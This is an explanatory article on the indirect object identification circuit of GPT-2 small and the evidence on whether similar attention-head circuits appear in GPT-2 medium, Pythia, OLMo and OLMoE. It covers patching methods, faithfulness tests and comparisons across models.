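# Does the indirect object identification circuit of GPT-2 small recur in GPT-2 medium, Pythia and Llama-class models?

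## What is indirect object identification, and how does GPT-2 small do it?

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence about two people with the name that has appeared only once. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a reader supplies "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced that answer to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internals compute its outputs, a circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that is responsible for some behaviour. By 2024 the IOI circuit was the most studied in any language model, according to *Transformer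 Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024).

### The task and its score

Four positions in the sentence matter, and they have standard labels:

> When Mary (IO) and John (S1) went to the store, John (S2) gave a drink to (END)

IO is the indirect object's name, and S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject. The model reads text in tokens, each usually a word or a piece of one. S1+1 is the token right after S1, here "went", and END is the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

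Wang and colleagues generated their test sentences by filling 15 templates with names, places and objects from short lists. The list of names had 100 common first names, each a single token. Each template came in two orders, with the IO name before or after the subject's first mention.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and exponentiates the scores to turn them into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the subject's name, so it is positive when the model scores the right answer higher. A logit difference of d makes the IO name e^d times as probable as the subject's name. A typical difference of 3.5 therefore puts the odds at about 33 to 1 (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56,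 and the model scored the IO name higher 99.3% of the time. The IO name's probability averaged only 49%, because such sentences can also continue with words that are not names, which the logit difference leaves out.

### What an attention head does

GPT-2 small keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, then passes through 12 layers. Each layer adds the outputs of 12 attention heads and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes the logits for the next token from the residual stream at END.

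An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a query at the current position and a key at every position so far. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position, and the weights add up to one. Giving weight to a position is called "attending" to it. The head also computes a value at each position, takes the weighted average of the values, and adds a transformed version of it to the residual stream at the current position.

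A head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, to which all earlier heads have already added their outputs. An earlier head can therefore influence a later head's queries, keys or values, and much of the work on this circuit consisted of finding out which. Heads are named by layer and position within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

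### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

The simplest way to test whether a head matters is to ablate it, meaning to remove its contribution, and see how much worse the model performs. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set a head's output to zero, perhaps because later components rely on its average output. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. These sentences followed the same templates as the IOI sentences but used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Averaging over them keeps what they have in common, such as the presence of a name at a certain position, but removes information about which name it is and whether it is a repeat. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have kept the information that a name is repeated, since they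 all repeat one.

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's output, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored output in place. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component is important for recalling where the landmark is.

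A patch of this kind affects everything downstream. It cannot separate a head that writes the answer from a head that merely influences another head that does. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these apart. It measures the effect of one sender head on a chosen receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of some later heads:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and save all activations from both runs.
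2. Run the IOI sentence again with every head held at its saved output, except the sender, which takes its output from the three-name sentence. The MLPs compute as usual.
3. Record what the receiver would have computed in this run.
4. Run the IOI sentence a last time, set the receiver to the recorded value, and let everything after it compute normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

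A large drop means that the route from sender to receiver carries something the task needs.

### From the answer back to the names

Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards, each time asking which heads fed the ones they had just found. They ended up with these seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Attends | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END to IO | Raises the logit of the name it attends to |
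| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END to names | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END to names, in varying ways | Takes over when the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END to S2 | Turns the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 to S1 | Marks the name as repeated and gives the position of S1 |
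| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 to S1+1 | The same, by another route |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 to S1 | Leaves a trace of the subject's name at S1+1 |

Path patching with the final residual stream as the receiver identified only a few heads in the last layers. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, and these are the name movers. Their average attention weight on the IO position is 0.59.

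To show that these heads copy the names they attend to, Wang and colleagues first compared attention with output across 500 sentences. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They then removed the attention step by passing the residual stream at a name's position directly through the head's value and output weights, as if the head attended only to that position. The name had one of the five highest logits in over 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Copying names is thus a general property of these heads' weights, but this doesn't explain why they attend to Mary rather than John.

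**S-inhibition heads.** In GPT-2, a position can only receive information from earlier positions, so the keys at IO cannot contain information about which name is repeated at S2. The selection therefore has to come from the name movers' queries at END. Path patching into those queries found four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which attend from END mainly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO, hence the term S-inhibition. Without these heads, the circuit's logit difference fell to 0.24, close to even odds between the names.

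**Duplicate-token heads.** The S-inhibition heads attend to S2, but their output contains the position of S1, so an earlier head must have moved that information to S2. Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and found four heads that mattered. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 back to S1. To check whether this behaviour is general, the researchers gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Both heads ranked among the model's top three for attending to a token's earlier occurrence.

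**Induction and previous-token heads.** The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from S2 to S1+1, as induction heads do. Interpretability researchers already knew that induction heads help continue repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, then when A appears again, an induction head attends from it to B and raises B's logit. It can find B only if an earlier head has written to B's position the information that A came before it. Path patching into the induction heads' keys at S1+1 identified the two heads that do this, 2.2 and 4.11. On the random sequences, the same two had the highest scores of all heads for attending to the previous token.

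In IOI, the induction heads' usual prediction, "went", is useless. The S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to S1 and as a sign that the name is a repeat. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how this works inside the head.

Wang and colleagues found three more members of these classes by searching separately for heads that affect the S-inhibition heads' keys. They called 0.10 a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head and 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" induction heads because these heads also attend to other tokens. The evidence for these three is weaker. Head 0.10 fails the random-token test and seems to attend to a token's earlier occurrence only when that token is a name.

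### The position signal and the token signal

Two signals can steer a name mover away from John. The first, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal, carries the name, so the name mover avoids "John" wherever it occurs. The second, the position signal, carries the position of S1, so the name mover avoids that position whatever name is there.

To see which of these the S-inhibition heads send, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Random names in the same places leave the position signal intact and make the token signal useless. Swapping the order of Mary and John in the first clause reverses the position signal, while John remains the repeated name. Making Mary the repeated name reverses both. With combinations of these changes they obtained six conditions and the following logit differences:

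| | Position signal original | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Token signal original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Token signal from a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Token signal reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two effects are roughly additive. If the position signal is scored as 1 or −1 and the token signal as 1, 0 or −1, the formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token reproduces the table with an average error of 7% of the baseline. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal, and reversing it alone makes the model prefer the wrong name.

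It also comes from the expected heads. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had S1 in a different position, the drop was at least 88% of that from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in a different name at the same position gave less than 8%. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the duplicate-token heads as passing on both the position and the identity of the name, but the 8% figure suggests that identity contributes little by this route. The S-inhibition heads may instead get the name directly from S2.

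Wang and colleagues could not fully determine what "position" means here. Putting a longer introduction before the sentence barely changed the result (3.56 before, 3.57 after), which rules out a count from the start of the text. They guessed that it meant the distance between S1 and S2. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, concluded instead that the signal depends on whether the repeated name comes before or after the word "and". They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. A feature-level analysis in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) fits this conclusion. In a sentence that opens with "John and Mary", induction features at S2 pick up the "and" that follows the first "John", and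 later features use it to find the name after "and". The original experiments could not have told the two explanations apart, because all 15 templates join the names with "and", so a subject that comes before "and" is also always further from S2.

The signal has a simple form, whatever it encodes. Makelov and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream at END, just after the S-inhibition heads, that separates the two name orders. Patching along this direction from a sentence with the opposite order made the model choose the wrong name 74.8% of the time. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, and 91% of its length lies in the part of the space that the name movers' queries depend on.

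The same study also found evidence that the method may mislead. A search inside the layer 8 MLP produced a direction that seemed to carry the signal, and patching it removed 46.7% of the logit difference. But patching the entire MLP output slightly improved performance instead. Makelov and colleagues concluded that patching the direction had activated a pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally.

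### Heads that work against the answer, and heads that step in

Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads, called negative name movers, attend to names just as name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training.

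*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a broader role. When earlier layers predict a word that appears in the context, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on web text. On an IOI sentence, the head suppresses the name that earlier heads are copying, even though that name is the right answer.

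Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. They ablated all three name movers to check that they had missed no copies, expecting the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by just 5%. They then repeated path patching on the ablated model and found other heads writing the answer. They kept the eight strongest, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four of these (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both, 11.2 attends more to S1, and 9.7 attends to S2 and lowers its score.

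Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, re-examined these heads with a method designed for dormant components. In their set-up, removing the name movers changed the logit difference by 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as expected if the backups compensate for the name movers. Gong and colleagues then ranked all remaining heads by how much more each mattered once the name movers were removed. This ranking recovered the eight backups with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was about 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular rather than to any damage of that size.

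It is less clear why a model would have such reserves. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might encourage redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which suggests that dropout isn't necessary. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it in several model families on ordinary text, though it was partial and varied a lot between prompts. In the IOI case, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to the negative name movers having less to suppress once the name movers are removed.

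### How much the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues set three tests for their account. One, faithfulness, is whether the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model when they mean-ablate everything outside it except the MLPs, which they left in place throughout. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it keeps 87% of the performance. The circuit contains 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a token position.

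Faithfulness alone is a weak test. If a model contains two separate circuits that can each produce the answer, someone who finds only one of them will get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when a circuit without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads was about as faithful as the full one.

Completeness, which is meant to catch such cases, requires that the circuit and the model stay similar when both lose the same heads. For a set of heads K, the incompleteness score is the gap between the circuit's logit difference without K and the model's logit difference without K. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers ran a greedy search for the sets with the largest gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mix heads from several classes in ways no one has interpreted. The circuit therefore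 fails this test, and parts of the model outside its 26 heads can do much of the task.

The minimality criterion tests whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing this head too would have a noticeable effect. All 26 heads passed, each changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. Some passed narrowly. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the logit difference changed from 0.45 to 0.41.

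Miller and colleagues later repeated the faithfulness test with small changes in method and found that the 87% score depends on how the test is run. The original test removed whole heads, although the circuit also specifies which heads feed which. When they instead removed the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name by a wider margin than the full model's did. Scores were lower when they replaced outputs with those from a single other sentence rather than an average, and when they ablated at every token position. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and the 87% is an average that includes many sentences on which the circuit does not match the full model well.

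The hand-built circuit is also not the best one available for its size. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) used an algorithm to select circuits that had fewer connections and deviated from the full model by 84 to 85% less. This does little to undermine the roles assigned to individual heads, which rest on path patching and attention patterns, but it does mean that the exact list of 26 heads deserves less weight than the mechanism.

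If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. This prediction held when Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the subject's name higher 23% of the time. An extra mention of John in the same place had no such effect (3.64, with 0.4% errors). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

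In 2022, Wang and colleagues did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. They also set the MLPs aside, though these clearly contribute. Knocking out the first MLP reverses which of the two names gets the higher logit, and knocking out all the later ones together brings the logit difference to −1.1.

Wang and colleagues also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again saw that a small number of heads write directly to the output, though not all of them attended to the two names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports a fuller replication, in which the negative head lowers the score of the subject, whereas its counterparts in GPT-2 small lower that of the indirect object. Wang and colleagues compared their detailed study of one small model to research on model organisms in biology, where a finding in one species is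 valuable because much of it holds in others. When they wrote, they could only hope that the IOI circuit would generalize in this way. The 26 heads could be specific to GPT-2 small and the way its training happened to go, or they could be one instance of how transformers in general solve this task.

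## What would show that another model has the same component?

A head's number gives only its place in one particular model. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with their weights would leave the model's output unchanged. Which head ends up with which job also depends on the random seed used for training. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) describes six training runs of the same small model, each from a different seed, that put the induction heads in different places. Models also differ in how many layers and heads they have. Pythia 1B, part of an open suite by the research group EleutherAI, has 16 layers of 8 heads, so it has no head 9.9.

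Saying that another model "has" the name movers can mean three things. The weakest is that some head in the other model attends to the same kind of position and writes the same kind of output as the name movers in GPT-2 small, and that it matters for the task. Showing this requires measuring the head's attention, testing what it writes, and removing or replacing its output.

A stronger claim is that the heads also connect in the same way. In GPT-2 small, the name movers attend to Mary because S-inhibition heads shape their queries, and the S-inhibition heads depend on heads that detect the repeated name. Another model could have working name movers but steer them by some other means. Path patching can settle this, whereas attention patterns cannot. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) expresses the result as a ratio. For the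 step into the name movers, it adds up the sizes of the effects that S-inhibition heads have through the name movers, then divides by the total for all heads that feed the name movers. If the total were 5 and the S-inhibition heads contributed 4, the ratio would be 80%, and heads of unknown function would account for the rest. The paper computes similar ratios for the steps before and after.

The third claim is that the whole computation is alike, meaning that the same information passes through both models and has the same effect on the answer. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the subject's first mention, and reversing that signal makes the model choose the wrong name. To show that another model performs the same computation, researchers have to alter the corresponding signal and check whether the output changes in the same way. The heads themselves don't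 have to match, because another model could spread one head's work over five or combine two jobs in one head.

### Scores for single heads

The copy score is the share of names that a head would copy if it attended to them. It was above 95% for GPT-2 small's name movers. To compute it, a researcher takes the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP, multiplies it by the head's OV matrix (the product of its value and output weights), and checks whether the name is among the five highest resulting logits. For negative name movers, Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of the OV matrix and repeated the calculation. The two negative heads in GPT-2 small scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Neither version measures attention, so a head could score 100% without ever attending to a name in an IOI sentence.

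The duplicate-token and induction scores have the opposite limitation, since they measure only attention. Both use a repeated run of random tokens, as the tests on GPT-2 small did. In "cup seven blue cup seven blue", a duplicate-token head at the second "seven" attends to the first "seven", three positions back, while an induction head attends to the first "blue", two positions back. For a run of L tokens, the duplicate-token score is the average attention weight on the token L positions back, and the induction score is the average weight on the token L − 1 positions back. A previous-token score is the average weight on the token one position back.

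A high duplicate-token score does not show what information the head passes on. Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether the query and key weights of the duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens and whether their OV matrices copy position information, but they had no time to do this in GPT-2 small. A low score isn't conclusive either, because head 0.10 seems to react to repeated names but not to repeated random tokens.

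The copy-suppression score, which McDougall and colleagues developed for head 10.7, asks how much of a head's effect on ordinary text remains if it can do nothing except suppress copies. A head's output is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. The researchers keep the contributions of only those 5% of tokens that the model, at that stage, most strongly predicts as the next word, and replace the others with averages. From each contribution they keep, they retain only the part that lowers that token's own logit. They then compare the model's predictions with the original ones, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is

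1 − (divergence with the restricted head) / (divergence with the head mean-ablated).

If mean ablation produced a divergence of 0.10 and the restricted head produced 0.03, the score would be 70%. The 76.9% reported earlier for head 10.7 is this kind of score.

S-inhibition heads need a different sort of test, because their function lies in their effect on other heads. Tigges and colleagues first use path patching to find heads that influence the name movers. They then remove the position signal from a candidate's output, leave the token signal in place, and require three results:

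- The logit difference falls, by way of the name movers.
- The name movers attend less to the indirect object.
- The name movers attend more to the subject.

The last condition matters because many kinds of damage would reduce attention to Mary. A head that passes must have been keeping attention off John in particular. In their work on Pythia, Tigges and colleagues combine these tests with minimum scores and an ablation requirement.

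### Heads that look right but do not matter

Attention alone is not enough to show that another model has the same component. In an invented example, head 14.2 of some model places 0.70 of its attention at END on the indirect object and 0.05 on each mention of the subject. This pattern is cleaner than that of GPT-2 small's name movers, which place an average of 0.59 on the indirect object. Yet mean-ablating head 14.2 leaves the model's logit difference unchanged at 4.0, while ablating head 11.5, which places only 0.40 of its attention on the indirect object, lowers it to 2.2.

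This can happen if earlier heads have written the answer, "Mary", into the residual stream at END before layer 14 runs. The query of head 14.2 then contains "Mary" and matches the key at Mary's position, so the head attends to the right name. But it might copy information about grammar from there that has no bearing on which name comes next.

Ablation can also make heads that matter look unimportant, because backup heads can compensate for their loss, as they do for GPT-2 small's name movers. Path patching to the output avoids this mistake because it prevents other heads from compensating.

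Xu looked for mismatches between attention and causal role in three models of similar size. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and were trained on different datasets. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers has 64 alternative networks, or experts, and 8 of them process each token, so about 1 billion of the model's 7 billion parameters are active at a time.

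For IOI, Xu used 500 prompts from a single template, half in each name order, and searched for heads with four attention patterns. To find name movers, Xu divided each head's attention from END to the indirect object by its attention from END to whichever mention of the subject received more. For S-inhibition heads, Xu required at least twice as much attention to the subject as to the indirect object, and an attention weight of at least 0.1. The other two patterns were those of previous-token and induction heads. Xu then mean-ablated all the heads in each group together. As a control, Xu ablated equally large groups of other heads from the same layers, drawn at random with ten seeds.

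The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the indirect object is the model's top prediction. The name-mover and S-inhibition screens used the five top-ranked heads, and their brackets show the average and standard deviation for the ten random groups.

| Ablated heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
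| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Pythia 1B is close to the invented case. Its head 13.1 attends about 20 times as much to the indirect object as to either mention of the subject, the sharpest name-mover pattern in the three models. But ablating it together with the four next-best candidates slightly improved accuracy. Xu concludes that these heads only read off an answer that earlier layers have computed, mainly with previous-token heads.

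Another of Xu's results suggests that conclusion is too strong. Ablating the name-mover and S-inhibition groups together lowered Pythia 1B's score by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition group alone, and reduced the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. The heads with the name-mover pattern therefore contribute once the S-inhibition heads are gone, as backup heads do. Xu did not use path patching, so we don't know whether they also write the answer in the intact model. Ablating previous-token heads lowered the score by 82 points but did not reduce Pythia's accuracy on a task about years, so the loss isn't simply a sign of a broken model. It also doesn't fit the GPT-2 small circuit well, because previous-token heads in that circuit help through induction heads, and ablating Pythia's induction heads lowered the score by 1 point.

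In OLMo 1B, the S-inhibition group has the clearest effect. The name-mover group's 17-point effect is within one standard deviation of the effect of random heads from the same layers. Xu describes OLMo's S-inhibition heads as lowering the subject's logit. But in GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads work by redirecting the name movers, while negative name movers lower a name's logit directly. A screen based on attention from END to the subject cannot distinguish these two types of head.

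In OLMoE, the apparent effect of an ablation depends heavily on the measure. Ablating the S-inhibition group left accuracy about the same but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The model still ranked the right name above the subject on nearly every prompt, but by a much smaller margin. Its accuracy is low even without ablation because its top prediction is not a name on about 41% of prompts. The 26-point gain from ablating previous-token heads may therefore have more to do with those other words than with the choice between the two names.

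Xu ran similar screens on three more tasks: completing a span of years with a later year, continuing sequences such as days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. In the city task, ablating the five heads that best matched the expected pattern raised Pythia's accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and ablating any one of them alone also raised it. Four of the five attend mostly to the first token. OLMoE depended most on previous-token heads in all three tasks, though in the year task the margin over the task-specific heads was only about one point.

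Xu's main result is that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same most important attention pattern at a comparable effect size. This result depends partly on the condition about effect size, because previous-token heads matter most in both OLMo and OLMoE on the city task, at 32 and 38 points. Xu also tested only one trained copy of each model, so the results can't separate differences that come from architecture or data from differences that another random seed might produce.

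Xu reports that GPT-2 small does not solve IOI and ranks the indirect object above the subject only 57% of the time. This baseline figure is hard to accept because Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. Something in Xu's set-up probably didn't suit GPT-2. The problem need not affect the three larger models, which ranked the names correctly on at least 99.6% of the same prompts.

### One model, many circuits

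Xu treats the differences in the table as evidence of three different implementations of IOI. That inference assumes each model has one circuit for the task, which a search will find. If a single model contains many circuits that pass the same tests, searches in two models could find different heads even if both models work the same way.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such alternatives in GPT-2 small. They describe a circuit as a set of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. The model has roughly 32,500 edges. Their algorithm gives each edge an adjustable score and uses gradient descent to find a small set that still does the task when all other edges carry zero. After finding one circuit, they search again with an added penalty for each edge reused from the first.

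For IOI, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both with 100% accuracy. They share 96 edges, 4.1% of all the edges in either, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. The overlap in heads and MLPs is 64.2%, compared with about 54% for random choices, because each circuit includes about 70% of the model's heads and MLPs.

The penalty increases the variety but is not its only cause. Two searches that differed only in their random seed had an overlap of 18.5%. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits found with the penalty. The same procedure on Pythia-160M gave 39 common edges, although those circuits were only about 80% accurate. Chen and colleagues argue that this variety is expected in large networks because there are so many possible edge sets that many will produce nearly the same output, and small differences do not matter if the correct name scores far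 enough above the alternatives.

But much of this variety comes from a lenient test. A circuit passes on a sentence if it makes the indirect object more probable than the subject, which guessing would achieve half the time. Chen and colleagues also tried another search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when circuits only had to get the task right, and by 34.0% when they had to reproduce the model's full set of output probabilities.

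Their smallest circuit passes the lenient test, but it probably reaches the answer in a different way from the full model. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. On its own it gets 86.7% of sentences right, even though 10.7 is a negative name mover, which in the full model attends mainly to the indirect object and lowers the logit of the correct name. In the isolated circuit, nothing feeds the head's queries and keys, so it probably attends equally to every position. It would then lower the logit of every word in the sentence, and John's more than Mary's because John appears twice.

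Chen and colleagues also tested whether these three edges are essential. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, though removing any two lowered it to about 31%. New searches that excluded all three failed to reach 80% on the mixed task, but succeeded when each search covered only one name order. That task is easier because, if the right name always comes first, a circuit can find it by its position without detecting a repeat.

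Different edges could still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, mainly on copying random sequences rather than on IOI. After "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". They kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a control that sampled words by their natural frequency. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for 75 circuits in all. Their algorithm, ACDC, removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set threshold.

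The average overlap between circuits from different frequency bands ranged from 76% in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. If these differences reflected separate mechanisms for rare and common words, the edges unique to one band should help mainly with that band. Bayat Makou and colleagues added these edges to a core common to all conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81 to 97% as large as the gain on the edges' own band. In all models but the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuits.

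Much of the apparent difference came from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges recurred in all three extractions from the same band, yet a circuit from one extraction worked about as well on another extraction's data. The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

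To check whether their method could tell different mechanisms apart, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits found for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer of about −6%. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small models built for the test.

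These results set a baseline for comparing models. If repeated searches in one model agree on a quarter of their edges, a similar level of agreement between two models is not evidence that they work differently. This problem affects Xu's comparison less, because it ranks all heads by fixed attention criteria instead of searching for a sufficient set. But it doesn't measure how much the ranking would vary between two training runs of the same model.

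Matching heads are also not enough to show that another model has the same component. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that the same IOI head can keep its general role while carrying different signals for different sentence templates. This is one reason some researchers compare models by the subspaces that carry the task's information rather than by their heads.

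## Does GPT-2 medium use the same circuit?

GPT-2 medium mostly uses the same circuit, according to the one detailed replication. The model has 384 attention heads (24 layers of 16), compared with GPT-2 small's 144. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found movers, inhibition heads and heads that detect the repeated name, connected in the same order as in GPT-2 small. The main difference is that GPT-2 medium has a negative mover that helps the model by lowering the subject's score, whereas the negative movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right answer.

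Merullo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the IOI heads also serve a second task, naming the color of one of several listed objects. GPT-2 small does poorly at that task, so they switched to GPT-2 medium and first had to find its IOI circuit. They used 1,000 sentences like those of Wang and colleagues. One says that Matthew and Robert enjoy themselves at a school and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", which the model should complete with "Matthew". GPT-2 medium scored the indirect object above the subject in 100% of the sentences, compared with 99.3% for GPT-2 small.

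### Three rounds of path patching

For path patching, Wang and colleagues took the replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names. In Merullo and colleagues' example, the replacement sentence keeps both names in place but has Matthew give the ring, which makes Robert the right answer. A patched head then raises the logit of the wrong name relative to the right one, instead of just losing its information. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit difference, this patch lowers the difference by about 1.0, while a patch from unrelated names lowers it by about 0.5. Effect sizes in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

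In the first round, Merullo and colleagues measured each head's effect on the output at END. Many heads in the last third of the model copy names. The main ones are 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15, and a comparison with a third task adds 16.2, 20.6 and 20.12. The more one of these heads attends to the indirect object, the more its output points toward that name. These heads attend much less to the subject. The paper gives no copy scores like those for GPT-2 small, so for IOI the evidence of copying comes from the heads' behavior on the test sentences.

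In the second round, Merullo and colleagues looked for heads that affect the movers' queries. They patched into five movers (14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4 and 19.15) and got much the same result with other selections. The inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 had the largest effects. The appendix on path patching has 13.14 instead of 13.13, but this is probably a misprint, since the main text and the plots of the heads' behavior both use 13.13.

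In the third round, patching into the inhibition heads' values revealed duplicate-token and induction heads. The most important of these heads also scored highly for duplicate-token or induction attention on repeated sequences of random tokens. The paper doesn't give a complete list for IOI, but it mentions 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9 as induction heads that contribute significantly. It gives duplicate-token head 6.4 and induction head 9.3 as examples from the color task, where the heads at this stage largely match those in IOI.

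The table compares the heads in the two models. Depth is the share of the model's layers that come before the head's layer, so a head in layer 9 of 12 has a depth of 75%.

| Role | GPT-2 small | Depth | GPT-2 medium | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0–25% | 6.4 | 25% |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 42–50% | 6.15, 7.2, 9.3, 9.9 | 25–38% |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 58–67% | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 (or 13.14) | 50–54% |
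| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 75–83% | 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 | 58–79% |
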